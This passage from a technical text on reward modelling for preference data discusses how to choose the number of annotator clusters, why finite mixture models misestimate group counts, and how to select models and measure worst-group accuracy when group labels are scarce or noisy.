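| 25 | 76.1% | 9.4 points |
| 30 | 74.7% | 16.9 points |
| 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes with the first five clusters. The accuracy gap between the best and worst clusters is smallest at 20, the number also chosen by silhouette score from the user profiles alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the wide gaps at 30 and 50 to clusters with too little training data, but part of the increase could be sampling noise. If every cluster had a true accuracy of 74% and 5,000 test examples were split equally among them, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points with five clusters and about 20 points with 50. Gaps are therefore hard to compare across numbers of clusters.

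There may be no correct number of groups to find. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied Bayesian mixtures in which the number of groups is unknown. They prove that if the assumed shape of a group is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding groups to correct the errors in shape. On gene-expression data, the estimate looked settled at any one sample size but rose as the sample grew. If the developer sets an upper limit, the estimate typically ends up at that limit.

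The theorem covers Gaussian mixtures, which a developer might fit to annotators' estimated preference weights. It does not directly cover mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, but these face the same pressure to split groups because people of the same type rarely have identical rewards. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls such misspecification frequent and perhaps invariable in practice. Cai and colleagues cite proofs that typical uses of priors like Dubey and colleagues' get the number of groups wrong even when the assumed shape is right. It is better to choose the number that improves predictions for new people than to treat it as a fact about the population.

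### Model selection without group labels

Every method here has settings to choose, and choosing them by average accuracy on held-out data can favour the model that relies most on a spurious feature. Lokhande and colleagues report several cases. On a version of the coloured digits, a method that needs no group labels had the highest average accuracy, 80%, but the lowest accuracy on the minority group, 10%. Group-robust training with full labels averaged 75%, with 50% on the minority group. On celebrity faces, the method without group labels averaged 96%, with 39% on the minority group, while the fully labelled method averaged 94%, with 80% on the minority group. On Waterbirds, however, the fully labelled method was best on both measures.

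Ordinary validation pairs have the same imbalance as the training pairs, so using the spurious feature raises average accuracy. In the patterning experiment, reweighting raised accuracy on bias-conflicting pairs and lowered it by about the same amount on bias-aligned ones. On a validation set with six bias-aligned pairs for every four bias-conflicting ones, average accuracy would therefore fall from 69.5% to 66.8%. A developer selecting by average accuracy would keep the original model, even though its worst-group accuracy is 14 points lower than the reweighted model's.

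In image and text classification, worst-class accuracy can partly substitute for group labels when selecting models. It is the accuracy on whichever class the model predicts least well. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that selecting by this criterion worked surprisingly well without any group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the same criterion when group labels are missing. The criterion does not apply to preference pairs, which have no fixed classes.

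A small validation set with group labels solves much of this problem. Lokhande and colleagues take the five settings with the best average accuracy and choose the one that does best on the minority. This avoids choosing a model that does well on the minority but badly on everyone else. The set must include enough pairs from the worst-performing group. Estimating a group's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 independent pairs from that group. If 40% of pairs are bias-conflicting, a random sample of about 960 would include that many. For an annotator type that makes up 10% of people, the sample would need about 3,850 pairs, and more if a few annotators supplied most of the labels.

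Group labels seem to be less useful for training when there are few of them. Lokhande and colleagues tested four datasets with group labels on about 10% of the training data. In three of them, group-robust training on the labelled part alone did worse on the minority than ordinary training on all the data. On Waterbirds, the labelled part had 508 images, only five of them from the smallest group. Their own method also uses the unlabelled data, by training against the worst assignment of groups that matches the estimated group sizes. On the minority, it beat ordinary training by 3 to 26 points but remained 11 to 31 points behind training with full labels.

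Labelled examples can also show how far to trust accuracy measured on inferred groups. Suppose a reward model is right on 75% of the majority's pairs and 50% of the minority's. If 40% of the pairs in the inferred minority group really come from the majority, measured accuracy on that group will be 60%, which is 10 points above the model's true accuracy on the minority. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses a small dataset with both true and noisy group labels to estimate how often members of each true group end up in each noisy one. The developer can use those rates to calculate accuracy on the true groups, provided that mistakes in the grouping are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. The error set doesn't meet that condition, because it is defined by a first model's mistakes, many of which a second model is likely to repeat.
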